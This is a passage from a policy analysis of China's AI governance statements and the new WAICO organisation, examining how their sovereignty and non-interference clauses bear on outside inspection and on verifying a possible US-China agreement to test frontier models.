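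WAICO's relationship with the UN can also be interpreted in different ways. Guterres attended the signing ceremony, which is a sign of goodwill but doesn't commit the UN to anything. Chinese officials have made support for the UN one of WAICO's three priorities, and China Central Television reported that WAICO would explore cooperation with the UN and regional organisations.

WAICO could be outside the UN without being its rival. The IAEA is also an independent organisation, and a 1957 agreement sets out its relationship with the UN, including regular reports to the General Assembly. WAICO could make a similar arrangement. Duplication is the more practical danger, because the UN also works on AI capacity building and small foreign ministries have few people to send to meetings in Geneva, New York and Shanghai. If those ministries prioritised the organisation that offered training and equipment,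 the Global Dialogue could lose some of the attention that China says it wants the UN to have.

A more ambitious idea is to give WAICO the power to monitor whether its members keep their AI commitments. It would have some advantages in this role because China is already a member and the organisation will have a treaty, a permanent secretariat and a Council that can create expert groups. One body can both help countries use a technology and inspect them, as the IAEA does, although the IAEA's inspection role was planned from the start.

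The current membership makes an inspectorate for frontier models much less attractive. Among the 37 named members, only China has companies close to the frontier of AI, so the inspectorate would inspect mostly Chinese companies and could not inspect their American competitors. China would have little reason to agree to that. Other governments might not trust the results, because the inspectors would be based in Shanghai and depend on the Chinese government for visas and perhaps much of their budget.

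These problems might be manageable if the United States joined, or if a separate AI treaty gave WAICO a limited task and let outside experts take part. Members would also have to give up some of the freedom from constraint that Chinese state media advertised when the first 29 countries signed. A government that joined for training and cheap software could fairly object that it never agreed to inspections.

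## What sovereignty and non-interference protect in these texts

A government that refused inspections would probably appeal to its sovereignty, meaning its final authority over its own territory and its independence from other states. Non-interference is the matching duty of other states to stay out of its internal affairs. The Chinese texts invoke these principles, or related ideas such as equal rights and "national conditions", in about twenty places, none of which mentions inspectors. Most of these clauses concern propaganda from abroad, companies that ignore local law, or countries that withhold technology.

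### What each clause guards against

The table sorts the main clauses by the danger they address. The last column combines Xi's July 2026 speech with the 2026 Chair's Statement.

| Danger | Initiative (2023) | Declaration (2024) | Action Plan (2025) | Speech and Statement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers that ignore local law | Suppliers should respect sovereignty and "strictly abide by" local laws | Obey the laws of the country receiving the product; respect its social system, traditions and values | None | None |
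| AI used to meddle in domestic politics | Opposes manipulating opinion, spreading disinformation and intervening in internal affairs | Joint action against manipulation of opinion and disinformation | None | None |
| Outside pressure on a country's own AI rules | "full respect for differences in policies and practices" | Strategies, laws and testing to suit "national conditions" | Respect for "developmental differences" | Respect for different social systems and cultures |
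| Denial of technology | Opposes exclusive groups, monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" | Avoid "technical barriers" | "reduce and remove technology barriers" | Opposes overstretching national security; calls for stable supply chains |

The supplier clauses protect the country that buys the AI. If a Chinese company sold a Kenyan hospital software for reading X-rays, the company would have to provide the safety evidence required by Kenyan law. Under the Chinese text of the Initiative, on the Foreign Ministry's website, suppliers should also accept the buying country's jurisdiction. A Kenyan court could then hear a patient's claim, and a Kenyan regulator could demand the company's records. Respecting Kenya's sovereignty would therefore expose Chinese AI to more outside scrutiny.

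Chinese companies have not always followed this recommendation. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The Initiative does not bind companies, so DeepSeek broke no promise of its own, but its answer contradicted what China had recommended.

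The clause on interference is narrower in Chinese than in English. The Chinese text opposes using a technological *advantage* (技术优势) to manipulate opinion and interfere in other countries, so it is aimed at those with better AI than their targets. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers only to "AI technologies". Both versions list "social systems and social order" alongside internal affairs, which is broad enough for a government to claim that a foreign chatbot threatened social order by explaining how to organise a strike.

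The clauses on a country's own rules come closest to giving a government grounds to resist outside checks. It could argue that its way of supervising AI companies is one of the "differences in policies and practices" that others should respect. However, the Initiative places this phrase in a proposal on reaching international consensus, next to calls for risk assessment and the sharing of best practices. The phrase seems meant for countries that cooperate while regulating AI differently.

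The denial of technology gets the most attention, against a background of American export controls. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi announced the Initiative. The drafters must have finished most of their work by then, but they already had a year's experience of the controls. The Initiative doesn't name the United States. China's ambassador to the UN had been blunter in July 2023, when he accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" to preserve its technological dominance (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*).

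If a few countries made an AI agreement among themselves and enforced it by cutting off chips to everyone else, China could object by quoting the Initiative almost word for word. It would have no similarly direct wording to quote against inspectors.

### Where the language comes from

The oldest source is the UN Charter of 1945, which says in Article 2(7) that nothing in it authorises the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except for enforcement measures ordered by the Security Council. Read literally, this restrains only the UN. In 2025, Yvon Mingashang, a member of the UN's International Law Commission, argued that the same limit must apply even more to individual states. He was proposing that the Commission, which helps develop international law, take up non-intervention as a new topic, partly because a closer study of what states do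 could help settle what the principle covers.

The International Court of Justice gave the best-known definition of wrongful intervention in 1986, when it ruled that the United States had unlawfully supported rebels in Nicaragua. The court described it as coercion over choices that a state is entitled to make freely, such as its political and economic system. Criticism alone would not meet that test, and most disinformation probably wouldn't either. The Initiative's clause is much broader because it opposes spreading disinformation with AI whether or not anyone is coerced.

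China's own tradition starts with the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which it set out with India in a 1954 agreement on trade with Tibet. They are mutual respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, mutual non-aggression, non-interference in each other's internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. Both countries had recently emerged from foreign domination, and the principles appealed to other new states with a similar history. The Initiative echoes them. Its fourth proposal begins with "mutual respect, equality, and mutual benefit" and then calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their size, strength or social system.

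The more recent doctrine of "cyber sovereignty" extends a state's authority over its territory to the internet within its borders. Xi set it out for a foreign audience at the World Internet Conference in 2015. He said that each country had the right to choose its own model of internet regulation and to take part in international governance as an equal, and that no country should seek dominance online or interfere in others' affairs. A good part of the Initiative's sovereignty language applies these same principles to AI.

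In the Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) traces the doctrine to China's wariness of the American-led system of internet governance in the 1990s. Few other countries copied the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign content, at first, but governments from Iran to India have since made growing use of content blocking and internet shutdowns, mainly for domestic political reasons.

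In 2020, China applied similar ideas to data. Its Global Initiative on Data Security called on companies to obey the laws of the countries where they operate, much as the AI Initiative did three years later. It also said that states should not use companies or individuals to obtain data stored in another country without that country's permission. This provision is more relevant to inspection than anything in the AI texts because it deals with outsiders' access to records, but it applies only to access without permission.

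The last main source is the Global Security Initiative, which Xi announced in 2022 as a general approach to international security. The preamble of the Global AI Governance Initiative borrows the phrase "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" from it. The Chinese government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023) lists twenty priorities for cooperation and attaches sovereignty or non-interference to some of them. Outsiders who help to settle regional conflicts should do so "under the premise of non-interference in internal affairs", and cooperation between police forces should respect each country's sovereignty. The item on AI, published eight months before the Global AI Governance Initiative, carries neither condition. It calls for an international mechanism with broad participation and for standards based on wide consensus.

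### How the wording changed between 2023 and 2026

Chinese diplomats were using the phrase "national conditions" (国情) for AI before it appeared in the 2024 Declaration, although the Initiative does not include it. In his July 2023 remarks, Zhang wanted countries to be free to build AI governance systems that suited their own conditions, stage of development and culture.

The phrase's subject matter changed more. Zhang applied it to ethics and regulation, and the Declaration to strategies, laws and testing. The Action Plan applies it to helping countries, especially in the Global South, develop AI technologies and services. A July 2026 Xinhua report on WAICO's future work applies it to the spread of AI through members' economies. The phrase was first a claim that countries could write their own rules, and later became largely a promise that aid and technology would suit local needs.

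The Initiative uses the word "sovereignty" twice, both times in the proposal on suppliers and interference. The word does not appear in the English text of the Declaration from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, although that text keeps the supplier clause and affirms every country's right to "independent development". The 2025 Action Plan lists respect for sovereignty among its objectives and principles, and point 11 makes it part of the basis for a global digital governance system. But the Action Plan has no clause on interference or exclusive groups.

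The general wording of 2025 is less precise about what it protects than the 2023 supplier clause, under which a company should obey the law of the country it sells to. A government could cite "respecting national sovereignty" to object to almost anything, including an inspection, so the 2025 wording is more useful to a government that wants to keep outsiders away from its AI laboratories. But a government could, with equal justification, agree to an inspection and call that an exercise of its sovereignty.

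The change probably reflects who is speaking more than a change of policy. The accusations appear in Zhang's remarks, the Initiative and Xi's speech, where China speaks for itself. The Declaration, the Action Plan and the Chair's Statement are written on behalf of a conference or an unnamed "we", and use milder terms such as "technical barriers" that other participants could more easily accept. China submitted the Initiative to the UN again four months after publishing the Action Plan, so it had not dropped the earlier objections.

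Under WAICO's principles, members are to respect national sovereignty and uphold "sovereign equality" (主权平等), according to Xinhua. This phrase comes from Article 2(1) of the UN Charter and means that states have the same legal standing regardless of their size or power. The published lists of WAICO's principles don't name non-interference, but they include it indirectly by referring to the Charter.

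The English text of Xi's July 2026 speech, as printed by BRICS Africa Channel, does not use the word "sovereignty". Right after calling for monitoring and emergency response, Xi objected to "over stretching the national security concept" in AI policy and to countries putting their own security ahead of everyone else's. The second objection comes from the Global Security Initiative, which rejects seeking security at others' expense. Chinese officials have long raised the first against American export controls, and the Foreign Ministry raised it in February 2025 against governments that restricted DeepSeek. Xi's contribution was to put it in the safety part of a major speech on AI, where he used it to warn other countries not to make safety a pretext for cutting China off.

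### The General Assembly resolution of 2024

Four days before the date on the Declaration, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building. Basu describes it as connecting AI, sustainable development and national sovereignty. Because the resolution concerns helping developing countries, sovereignty most naturally means here that the recipient country decides what it needs. The resolution also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a milder version of the Initiative's complaint about barriers and exclusive groups.

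The Assembly adopted the text by consensus, with support from the United States. Although the text is not binding, this makes it better evidence of what other governments can accept than any of China's own statements. It also suggests that references to sovereignty need not prevent an agreement on AI. The United States had little difficulty accepting the principle in a text that placed no requirements on its companies and did not mention export controls.

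Other governments have since built on it. In September 2025, leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) met in Tianjin and said that, in line with the resolution, all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* also reproduces a separate declaration on AI, in which members agreed to coordinate governance rules and technical standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty". These governments evidently considered sovereignty compatible with some common rules. The separate declaration lists nine countries as its authors but not India, the organisation's tenth member, which shows that support for this language is uneven even among China's partners.

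### State control or equal standing

Basu reads this language critically. In his view, China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control rather than protect individual freedom, and wants global institutions to reflect that approach. He sees UN resolutions and other diplomatic texts as giving it legitimacy, while exports of Chinese technology spread it in practice.

The clauses partly support him, because they protect states and give citizens no claim against their own government. The reference to "social order" is especially useful to a government that treats dissent as disorder. China's national standard for chatbots, for example, lists incitement to overthrow the socialist system among its first risks. A foreign company would have to meet that standard to offer a chatbot in China, and under the Initiative, meeting it would count as respecting Chinese sovereignty.

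But the same clauses would protect a democracy's rules equally well. When the European Union makes foreign companies follow its AI Act, it is using the right the Declaration gives every country to write laws for its own conditions. None of the texts calls for other governments to censor anything. If China's political standards spread abroad, they will more likely spread through Chinese products and training courses than through the sovereignty clauses.

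Basu warns that a Chinese-made language model might censor content on the right to protest wherever people used it. A model sold in Brazil, for example, could then apply Chinese political limits to Brazilian users. Brazil could object under the Initiative, which tells suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and opposes the manipulation of public opinion. A supplier could reply that a model that avoids a subject is not manipulating anyone, and the texts don't settle the point.

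A related criticism is that sovereignty shields governments from scrutiny. The best evidence is China's response to a 2022 UN human rights office report on serious abuses in Xinjiang, which it rejected partly as interference in its internal affairs. China could respond the same way to foreign criticism of how it uses AI for surveillance, and the Initiative's clause on policy differences would support that response. The supplier clauses favor scrutiny, but they help only countries that buy Chinese AI. They would not let outsiders examine a model that a company or the army used only inside China.

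Chinese scholars start instead from the weakness of most countries relative to a few technological powers. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin, of Fudan University, defend "sovereign AI", meaning state-led governance of the technology. They describe sovereignty as supreme authority at home, which lets a government balance industrial growth against security risks, and independence abroad, which lets a country pursue its own strategy and seek international influence.

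They argue that AI changes quickly and is hard to control, so a state needs to be able to deal with security problems itself. AI also affects many areas at once, which calls for central coordination. But because the data, chips and expertise behind it move across borders, they see little sense in complete self-sufficiency and favour autonomy that remains open to foreign technology. They cite Brazil and Indonesia as cases where sovereign AI has helped countries gain technological independence, protect national security and make themselves heard in international debates.

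The clauses on equal rights and exclusive groups fit this account well, as does the Chinese wording on technological advantage, which is aimed at the strong. But in describing sovereignty at home, the scholars largely concede Basu's point about the state. They see central authority as a way to manage risk, and do not show what would stop a government from using it against its critics.

Zhang Shuyan and Chen recommend that developing countries run open-source models locally. A health ministry with a model on its own computers would be more independent, because it could keep patients' data in the country and the supplier could not switch the model off. The model would still reflect its original training, including any political limits, although a country with enough expertise could retrain it.

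China's membership of the group that needs protection is harder to accept. The two scholars call it a "natural member" of the Global South, but compared with Laos or Togo, China is one of the technological powers. It also restricts exports for its own reasons. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have needed a licence to export gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips. China says its controls do not target any country, but a manufacturer that could not get a licence might see little difference between them and the "unilateral coercive measures" that the Initiative opposes.

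Developing countries have not simply taken China's side. In May 2026, Basu wrote that they had not endorsed China's diplomatic push on AI or backed the new institutions it proposed. Two months later, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and many others signed WAICO's founding agreement, so his claim about the institutions is out of date. But he may still be right that many of these governments are willing to consider China's emphasis on the state and public order, also see value in human rights safeguards, and want to work with several powers at once. WAICO membership leaves them free to work with other powers.

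China's position is hardest to apply when a country uses its sovereignty against Chinese AI. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 on security grounds. Under the Declaration, a country may write AI rules to suit its own conditions, and foreign suppliers should obey them. Under Xi's later wording, China could say the same ban overstretches the idea of national security. The texts contain no test for distinguishing a legitimate security measure from an excessive one.

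## Whether the texts leave room for verifying an agreement between states

None of China's proposals mentions verifying an AI agreement, but their wording isn't enough to conclude that China would refuse verification. China has accepted hundreds of inspections under another treaty, although it has bargained over when inspectors may come and limited where they can go.

### The argument for exclusion

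The argument that the texts rule out outside verification runs as follows:

1. The texts leave the testing of AI to national authorities.
2. Verification needs evidence from outside those authorities.
3. No clause gives outsiders access to models, laboratories or records.
4. The texts make respect for sovereignty a governing principle.
5. Therefore, the texts exclude outside verification.

The first premise is mostly right. Only the Declaration expressly assigns testing to countries, but that is also the most natural reading of the other testing clauses. A speech by Zhang offers a little evidence against it. In July 2023, three months before the Initiative, he told the UN Security Council that "we" needed to strengthen the evaluation of AI over its entire life cycle, so that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". He was describing what the international community should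 do, but he proposed no body to do it. In any case, assigning testing to national authorities doesn't prevent others from checking their work. IAEA inspectors, for example, check the accounts that governments keep of their nuclear material.

The second premise follows from the meaning of verification, but outsiders can gather evidence without entering a laboratory. Foreign testers can download an open-source model, satellites can photograph a data centre, and trade records can show who bought the chips. Other governments could therefore learn something about a state's compliance even if it admitted no inspectors.

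The third premise is correct as far as the public record goes. According to Magliveras, Article 3 of WAICO's founding agreement restricts the organisation to civilian AI. The functions he lists from that article include coordinating governance rules and promoting interoperability, but not inspection.

The fourth premise is truer of the Action Plan and WAICO's principles than of the Initiative and the Declaration.

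Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow without the further premise that the texts forbid whatever they don't provide for. That is a poor way to read a policy statement by a government that remains free to sign treaties. None of the three statements mentions a direct channel to Washington for reporting AI incidents, yet China agreed to set one up in September 2026.

### When silence counts as evidence

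The three statements gave their drafters little occasion to mention verification, because they contain no binding promise to check. The Chinese government had a much better occasion in November 2025, when it published a white paper on arms control, so an omission there would be more revealing.

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) mentions verification, a standard arms control tool, in connection with nuclear disarmament, nuclear tests, the production of fissile material for bombs, biological weapons and chemical weapons, but not in its chapter on outer space, cyberspace and military AI. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* describes that chapter as the main departure from the white papers of 1995 and 2005.

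The lack of an AI treaty to verify is only a partly convincing explanation, because China supports verification for a treaty on fissile material and a protocol on biological weapons, neither of which exists. But diplomats have discussed both for decades, and the 1995 mandate for the fissile material talks already called for a verifiable treaty. For AI, governments have yet to agree on what a treaty would forbid.

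Outer space may be the closer parallel. China and Russia proposed a treaty against placing weapons there in 2008 and revised it in 2014, and their draft leaves verification to a possible later protocol. If China took the same approach to AI, it would want to agree on the rules first and discuss checks afterwards. American officials criticised the space draft for deferring verification, and they would probably object to an AI agreement that did the same.

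The white paper's passage on cyberspace is the least favourable to inspections. It says every country has the right to exercise jurisdiction over the digital infrastructure, data and related activities on its territory, which would include any data centre used to train AI. However, a government with jurisdiction over a data centre can still agree to let inspectors in.

### Two ways of consenting

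The main objection to the argument for exclusion is that a state that agrees to inspections is exercising its sovereignty rather than giving it up. The Permanent Court of International Justice settled the general point in 1923, when it held that the right to enter into international engagements is "an attribute of State sovereignty". The case began in 1921, when Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon*, which was carrying munitions to Poland, through the Kiel Canal. The court ruled against Germany because the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with it.

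The principle of non-interference is no greater an obstacle to verification. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice defined wrongful intervention as involving coercion, and an inspection under a treaty that the host state freely signed is not coercive.

The objection shows that China could accept inspections without contradicting its principles, but not that it would want to, or what kind of consent it would give. A government can consent once, in a treaty, and then have to admit inspectors whenever the rules call for a visit, or it can reserve the right to refuse each visit. The second arrangement gives other countries much less assurance, because a government with something to hide could refuse the visit that would reveal it.

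China prefers to decide for itself how transparent to be about its nuclear weapons. According to the white paper, states should carry out nuclear transparency "voluntarily in accordance with their national conditions", and openness about intentions and policies currently matters most. The Declaration also uses the phrase "national conditions" in its clause on testing AI. If China meant the same thing by the phrase in both documents, it would be willing to explain its testing policy but reluctant to let others count its models or see their test scores.

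### China's record with inspectors

China joined the IAEA in 1984 and, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts it, "voluntarily placed its civilian nuclear facilities" under the agency's safeguards, a system of reports and inspections. IAEA records show that the safeguards agreement came into force in September 1989. The word "voluntarily" is accurate because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined in 1992, doesn't require safeguards in the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, and China decides which facilities to offer.

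China then signed an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that normally requires a state to provide more information and allow visits to more places. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010) notes that in 2002 China became the first nuclear-weapon state to complete the domestic procedures for bringing its protocol into force. But China's protocol covers only information and not the extra visits, which the agency calls complementary access, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese site that follows nuclear disarmament. The French, British and American protocols allow these visits. The same site says safeguards are applied in a more limited way in China and Russia than in the other three countries.

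China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that it can accept international inspectors. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 on-site inspections, more than any other member, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. These figures come from the Chinese white paper, and they partly reflect the size of China's chemical industry, since China also has the most declared industrial facilities. Even so, China accepted these inspections under a treaty it joined while insisting on its sovereignty as firmly as it does now.

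In the same white paper, China asks the convention's organisation to strengthen "political review, supervision, and verification" of Japan's work to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China. Chinese officials evidently value verification when another country's compliance is in doubt.

Nearly all of these were routine visits. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. So the record doesn't show how China would react if foreign inspectors chose the site.

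China's record on the nuclear test ban treaty gives some idea of how it approaches verification. China signed the treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it, and it is not in force. China does host part of the treaty's monitoring network. Five of its seismic and radionuclide stations have been certified since December 2016, and an infrasound station in Kunming, which detects low-frequency sound from distant explosions, was certified in August 2025. During the negotiations, China accepted the idea of on-site inspections but wanted them to be hard to launch, and it argued over how many other governments would have to approve one. The final text requires approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council.

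For biological weapons, China advocates a legally binding protocol "with an effective verification mechanism". Negotiators had a draft in 2001, but the United States rejected it, saying that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Supporting a protocol commits China to little while another country blocks it, so this position is weaker evidence than the chemical inspections. Still, China would find it awkward to argue that verifying laboratories is wrong in principle.

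China has also refused an outside investigation. In July 2021 the World Health Organization proposed a second study of the origins of Covid-19 that would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China had admitted an international team earlier that year, but a deputy health minister publicly rejected the new proposal. No treaty obliged China to accept it, and the request came during a bitter dispute over whether a laboratory accident had started the pandemic. Negotiators of an AI agreement could reasonably conclude that they should settle the terms of access before an accident, because any request afterwards would sound like an accusation.

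These cases suggest that China will accept routine visits to sites it has declared, under rules that also apply to other countries. It has been much more reluctant to accept visits when outsiders could choose the site or when a visit would reveal the size of its arsenal.

### Why AI would be harder

China accepted nuclear safeguards that excluded its weapons programme, and it accepted inspections for chemical weapons, which it had agreed to give up. It does not intend to give up advanced AI. An AI agreement would give inspectors some access to a technology in which China hopes to lead, and some of those inspectors would probably come from its main rival.

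The inspectors might also learn too much. Unlike a visitor to a chemical plant, someone with full access to an AI model's files could copy the product onto a portable drive. American companies would worry about this at least as much as Chinese ones. Testers could query the model through a terminal without seeing its files, but they would then have to trust that it was the same model the company planned to release.

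Plutonium can be weighed, but the result of an AI test depends on which questions the testers ask and how hard they try to bypass the model's safeguards. Two honest teams could therefore disagree about whether a model was safe, so an agreement would have to specify the test in detail before either state could accuse the other of breaking it.

The division between civilian and military AI also makes verification difficult. WAICO and the two new UN bodies deal only with civilian AI, while the AI section of China's arms control white paper deals only with military uses. A single data centre can serve both, so a government could keep inspectors out of a site by calling it military. Other governments would have no existing forum where they could easily object.

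An agreement on AI may in one respect be easier to verify than one covering the chemical industry, because there would be far fewer places to watch. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they need very large buildings full of specialised chips.

### Chinese scientists, scholars and former officials

Some Chinese experts have gone well beyond the government's position. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Venice in September 2024 calling for international funds for research on AI safety and verification. The aim was to let states check safety claims made by developers and other states. The signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. A later statement from the series, issued in Shanghai the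 week the Action Plan appeared, called for global "red lines" for AI behaviour that others could verify.

Neither statement commits the Chinese government to anything, because Fu Ying had left the foreign ministry years earlier and the scientists signed as individuals. Their participation suggests that verification can be discussed in China, since a former vice minister would be very unlikely to sign something Beijing saw as an attack on its sovereignty. It is less clear whether officials agree with the idea or simply see no harm in experts exploring it.

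Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, has made the fullest case for an international body with real powers. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Huang proposes a WAICO that could set safety standards and monitor compliance, with the IAEA's inspections as one of several models. States would first sign a general convention and later add protocols with stricter duties, one of which could create a facility for evaluating frontier models. Huang accepts that states have sovereign authority over AI at home, but argues that AI's effects across borders give other countries a legitimate interest in how a state uses that authority.

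One of Huang's models would fit especially well with China's language about national conditions. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that departs from an international aviation standard can keep its own rule but must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization of the difference, so that other countries know about it. An equivalent rule for AI would let China keep its own testing system but require it to disclose where that system fell short of the common standard. This would not amount to verification, because other countries would still depend on China's word.

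Huang's article came out eight days after the signing in Shanghai, but it describes an ideal organisation with far more powers than the real one. The official summaries omit the Council's voting rules, but Magliveras describes them. Under Article 7, the Council decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With the 29 original signatories as members, a meeting would need at least 20 of them, and if only 20 attended and voted, 14 votes could carry a decision. No single member, including China, could therefore block a proposal to set up an expert group on testing. But inspection isn't among the organisation's listed functions, so a vote would be a doubtful basis for sending inspectors to a member that objected. Under Article 17, that member could also leave after giving a year's notice.

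### The UN call of November 2026

The Chinese government had a good opportunity to state its view in late November 2026. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

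According to Xinhua's Chinese report of the same speech, Guterres said that no single model for dealing with AI risks would suit every country, and called for comparable assessments, common terminology and a greater capacity in each country to test AI under local conditions. The report includes the call for independent oversight but omits the one-year deadline. Its word for oversight is 监督 (*jiandu*), which also appears in the Initiative.

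He repeated the call the next day at the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him asking for common baselines for frontier systems and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks". Verifying a risk means establishing that a model is dangerous, which is different from checking whether a government has kept a promise, but the independent oversight he wanted could cover both.

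China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke in the same debate. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he supported the UN as the main channel for governing technology and opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty. The Chinese version adds that he called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and for a governance framework and standards based on broad consensus. Neither report mentions a response from him to the proposals for independent oversight or a one-year deadline.

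The public record up to early December contains no direct Chinese reply to Guterres and no official remark from 2026 on verifying an AI agreement. Fu and Guterres both wanted a framework and a central role for the UN. The condition of broad consensus could let a few reluctant governments, including China, hold up any oversight they disliked. Fu may have prepared his speech before Guterres spoke in Barbados, so his failure to mention oversight is weak evidence of opposition.

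His remarks were also consistent with what Chinese officials had said all autumn. At the Security Council on 23 September, according to Xinhua, Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and mechanisms for cross-border cooperation, and said every country had the right to choose its own AI technology. He didn't describe the cooperation mechanisms, which could include mutual checks.

Earlier that month, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for AI companies to slow frontier development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded by criticizing fear-mongering and "vicious competition". He was more constructive the next day. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require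 practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports him saying that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that safeguards were needed promptly to keep AI from getting out of control. He didn't discuss how countries could check that others had slowed down, although a slowdown that nobody could verify would be hard to sustain.

China's preference for the UN doesn't rule out an agreement with one other country. When a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with the United States marked a change of position, Guo called it an important way to promote AI for good, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). China would be less receptive to an agreement among the United States and its friends. Responding on 16 November to an AI declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries,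 another spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive groups, Yicai reported.

### An agreement between two states

Suppose China and the United States agreed to test every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations before its release, and to let outsiders check the results. The table sorts the duties they might take on. "New consent" means the texts neither require the duty nor conflict with it, so China would have to accept it in the agreement.

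| Duty | Closest wording in the texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test large models before release | Calls for testing systems and the safe deployment of frontier models | Supported, though no text requires a test before release |
| Use a common size threshold | Tiered management, with no figures | Compatible, with new consent |
| Report large training runs and test results to the other state | Sharing information on risks and threats | Compatible, with new consent |
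| Let outsiders repeat the tests | None | Compatible, with new consent |
| Admit inspectors to an undeclared site at the other state's request | Respect for sovereignty | In tension, unless the agreement limits such requests |
| Let American suppliers track chips inside China | Opposition to using a technological advantage to interfere | In tension |
| Cut off chip sales after a breach | Opposition to "unilateral coercive measures" | In tension |

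A company in Hangzhou that finished such a model would first run the agreed tests, including one for whether the model could break into a power company's network. It would send the results to the Chinese regulator, which would pass them to a joint office. Up to this point, the process would resemble China's existing filing system, with different questions and one extra recipient. The Chinese side would have to decide which results counted as state or trade secrets.

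A team of Chinese and American testers would then visit the company, repeat a sample of the tests, add some questions the company hadn't seen, and compare the scores. A similar team would do the same in San Francisco. This joint testing is the central duty in the example, and no Chinese text supports or opposes it. The chemical inspections are the most useful precedent, because they too involve visits to commercial sites the host government has declared.

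These visits would not reveal an undeclared model. One way to look for one would be to search for the data centre training it. In training, an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, carries out roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, so a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. With cooling, they would use about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites could probably find a site that size, but they couldn't show whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company could also divide the work among several smaller sites.

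To settle such doubts, the agreement would need a procedure for visiting undeclared sites, which China's record suggests would be the hardest part to negotiate. China would almost certainly reject a rule that let the United States send inspectors wherever it liked. It might accept a rule that required evidence and the approval of a joint panel, since it accepted a similar requirement in the test ban treaty. It would also want the same right to visit American sites, which the United States might find just as hard to grant.

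Another option would be to track the chips themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would go much further than this example, discusses ways to locate and monitor existing AI chips. The method would matter a great deal to Beijing. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip could be tracked or shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. A register that both governments kept and audited would avoid some of that suspicion, because neither side would depend on hidden features in the other's products.

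If China cheated, the obvious American response would be to cut off chip sales, but the Initiative opposes measures of that kind when a state imposes them unilaterally. The two governments could reduce this conflict with the Initiative by agreeing on penalties in advance. They could also rely on the general law of treaties, which lets one party suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other. In this example, the United States could then release its own models untested, which would punish China but also bring back the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.
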